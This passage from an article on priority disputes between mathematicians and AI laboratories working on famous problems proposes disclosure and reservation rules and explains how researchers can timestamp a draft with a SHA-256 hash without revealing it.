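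A company loses little by disclosing how it worked on a result that is already public. OpenAI has given the start date and length of its Navier–Stokes effort, but a start date can mean the day somebody chose the problem, the first agent's launch or the first prompt about the disputed method. A useful rule would require companies to disclose all three dates. It should also cover what staff told one another, because a person who chooses which of the agents' ideas to pass on can steer the work without typing a mathematical hint.

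The ban on working on problems that a company learns of through customers is attractive but hard to apply to famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, which every laboratory already knows about. A company could avoid the rule by registering a list of 4,000 problems in advance and saying that it had always planned to try them all. Customers could abuse the rule by mentioning a problem to a company to stop it from working on that problem. A narrower version would forbid staff to use an unpublished lemma or strategy that they learned from a customer, but leave the famous problem open to everyone.

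Tao suggested that mathematicians might need to declare some classes of problems off-limits to automated solvers. This would require nearly everyone's cooperation, since one person with a strong model could break the agreement. The boundary would also be hard to draw, because a strict ban would have stopped Buckmaster and Alpöge, who used AI throughout their project, as well as OpenAI. Gerko's narrower proposal is that Anthropic and OpenAI stop competing to solve old problems by using vast amounts of computing on models the public can't access. Only a few companies would have to agree, though an agreement between competitors might raise antitrust questions.

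A temporary reservation seems more practical than a permanent one. Auffinger points to the Fort Lauderdale Agreement of 2003, under which biologists who released genetic data early could expect others to recognise their contribution, and funders shared responsibility for making it work. A mathematician could similarly publish a research plan and ask others to leave it alone for a year while her student works on it. Academics who ignored the request would risk their reputations, but a company might care less about that and could use the plan to see exactly where to look.

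The last rule reduces V, the value of winning. If the $50 million in the earlier example fell to $25 million, the company would need a 26% chance of success, instead of 13%, to break even. Tao proposed that AI companies compete to be first with a new mathematical insight rather than with a solution. Journals can also help. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has considered papers by teams scooped within the previous six months, treating the second result as useful confirmation. The Clay Institute makes prize candidates wait at least two years after publication, which gives other mathematicians time to judge the work. But OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, and a company that mainly wants attention from customers and investors can ignore journals and prize committees.

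Separation and disclosure would not stop a rumour from setting off a race to publish, but they look like the best rules to start with, because one company can adopt them without waiting for its rivals and an outsider could check them.

No laboratory appears to have publicly promised to follow any of the six rules in full. After the complaints in August about how it credited earlier work, OpenAI said it would make updates "consistent with standard academic practice". It has since announced an advisory group on mathematics and published the prompts for ten of its October results.

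### Proving a draft's date without revealing it

Researchers can't stop gossip, but they can prove that they had a result before it began. Scientists once did this with anagrams. In 1610, Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a scrambled sentence announcing that Saturn appeared to have companions on either side. Kepler rearranged the letters, almost correctly, into a different sentence about two moons of Mars. The anagram kept Galileo's discovery secret, but the same letters could support more than one claim.

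A cryptographic hash avoids this ambiguity. It is a digital fingerprint of the kind an auditor could use to check a company's training manifests. With the standard method SHA-256, for example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Suppose the mathematician has a draft that she isn't ready to publish.

1. She saves a final copy of the draft, with the authors' names and any Lean files in it.
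2. She adds a long random string, r, to the beginning. Without it, somebody who guessed a short text could hash the guess and check whether the codes matched.
3. She calculates the hash, which has 64 characters:

h = SHA-256(r followed by the draft)

4. She gives h to an independent timestamping service, which never sees the draft. Some services sign the hash together with the time. OpenTimestamps, a free one, anchors it in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.
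5. She keeps several exact copies of the file and the timestamp. Re-exporting the PDF could change hidden data and therefore the hash.
6. When she wants to prove the date, she releases the file, including r. Anyone can recalculate h and compare it with the timestamped code.

To cheat, she would need two different files with the same hash, so she could timestamp one and reveal the other. The best known general method needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At 10²¹ attempts a second, roughly the speed of the whole Bitcoin network, this would take about ten billion years.

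The hash proves that the file existed by a certain date. It doesn't prove that she wrote it, since a thief could hash a stolen draft, or that nobody else had the result earlier. It also doesn't show that the proof is correct, although readers could later check any Lean files inside. Someone could also timestamp two files, one predicting that fluids can blow up and the other that they can't, then reveal only the correct one. This works for a bare claim but is much less useful for a complete proof.

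A hash also doesn't show what a company did with her conversations. If the company publishes the same argument from its model a month later, the timestamp shows that she had it first, but the company may have found it independently.

Hashes can be more useful when both sides make them. Before a first phone call about overlapping results, the mathematician and the laboratory could each timestamp their current proofs, and the laboratory could also timestamp its prompts and logs. Neither side could then improve its proof with what it heard on the call and claim to have had the improved version beforehand. For this to work, she has to insist on exchanging hashes before she describes her method, even if the laboratory is friendly or in a hurry.

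She should also agree with her coauthors on what they will tell colleagues, since a casual remark that "the forced version works" could help a rival more than a page of failed calculations. She should post the hash without a label, because calling it "proof of Navier–Stokes blowup" would start the rumour she wants to avoid. If the draft is already readable, posting it as a preprint may serve her better than hiding it, because mathematicians still give priority mainly to the first public result.
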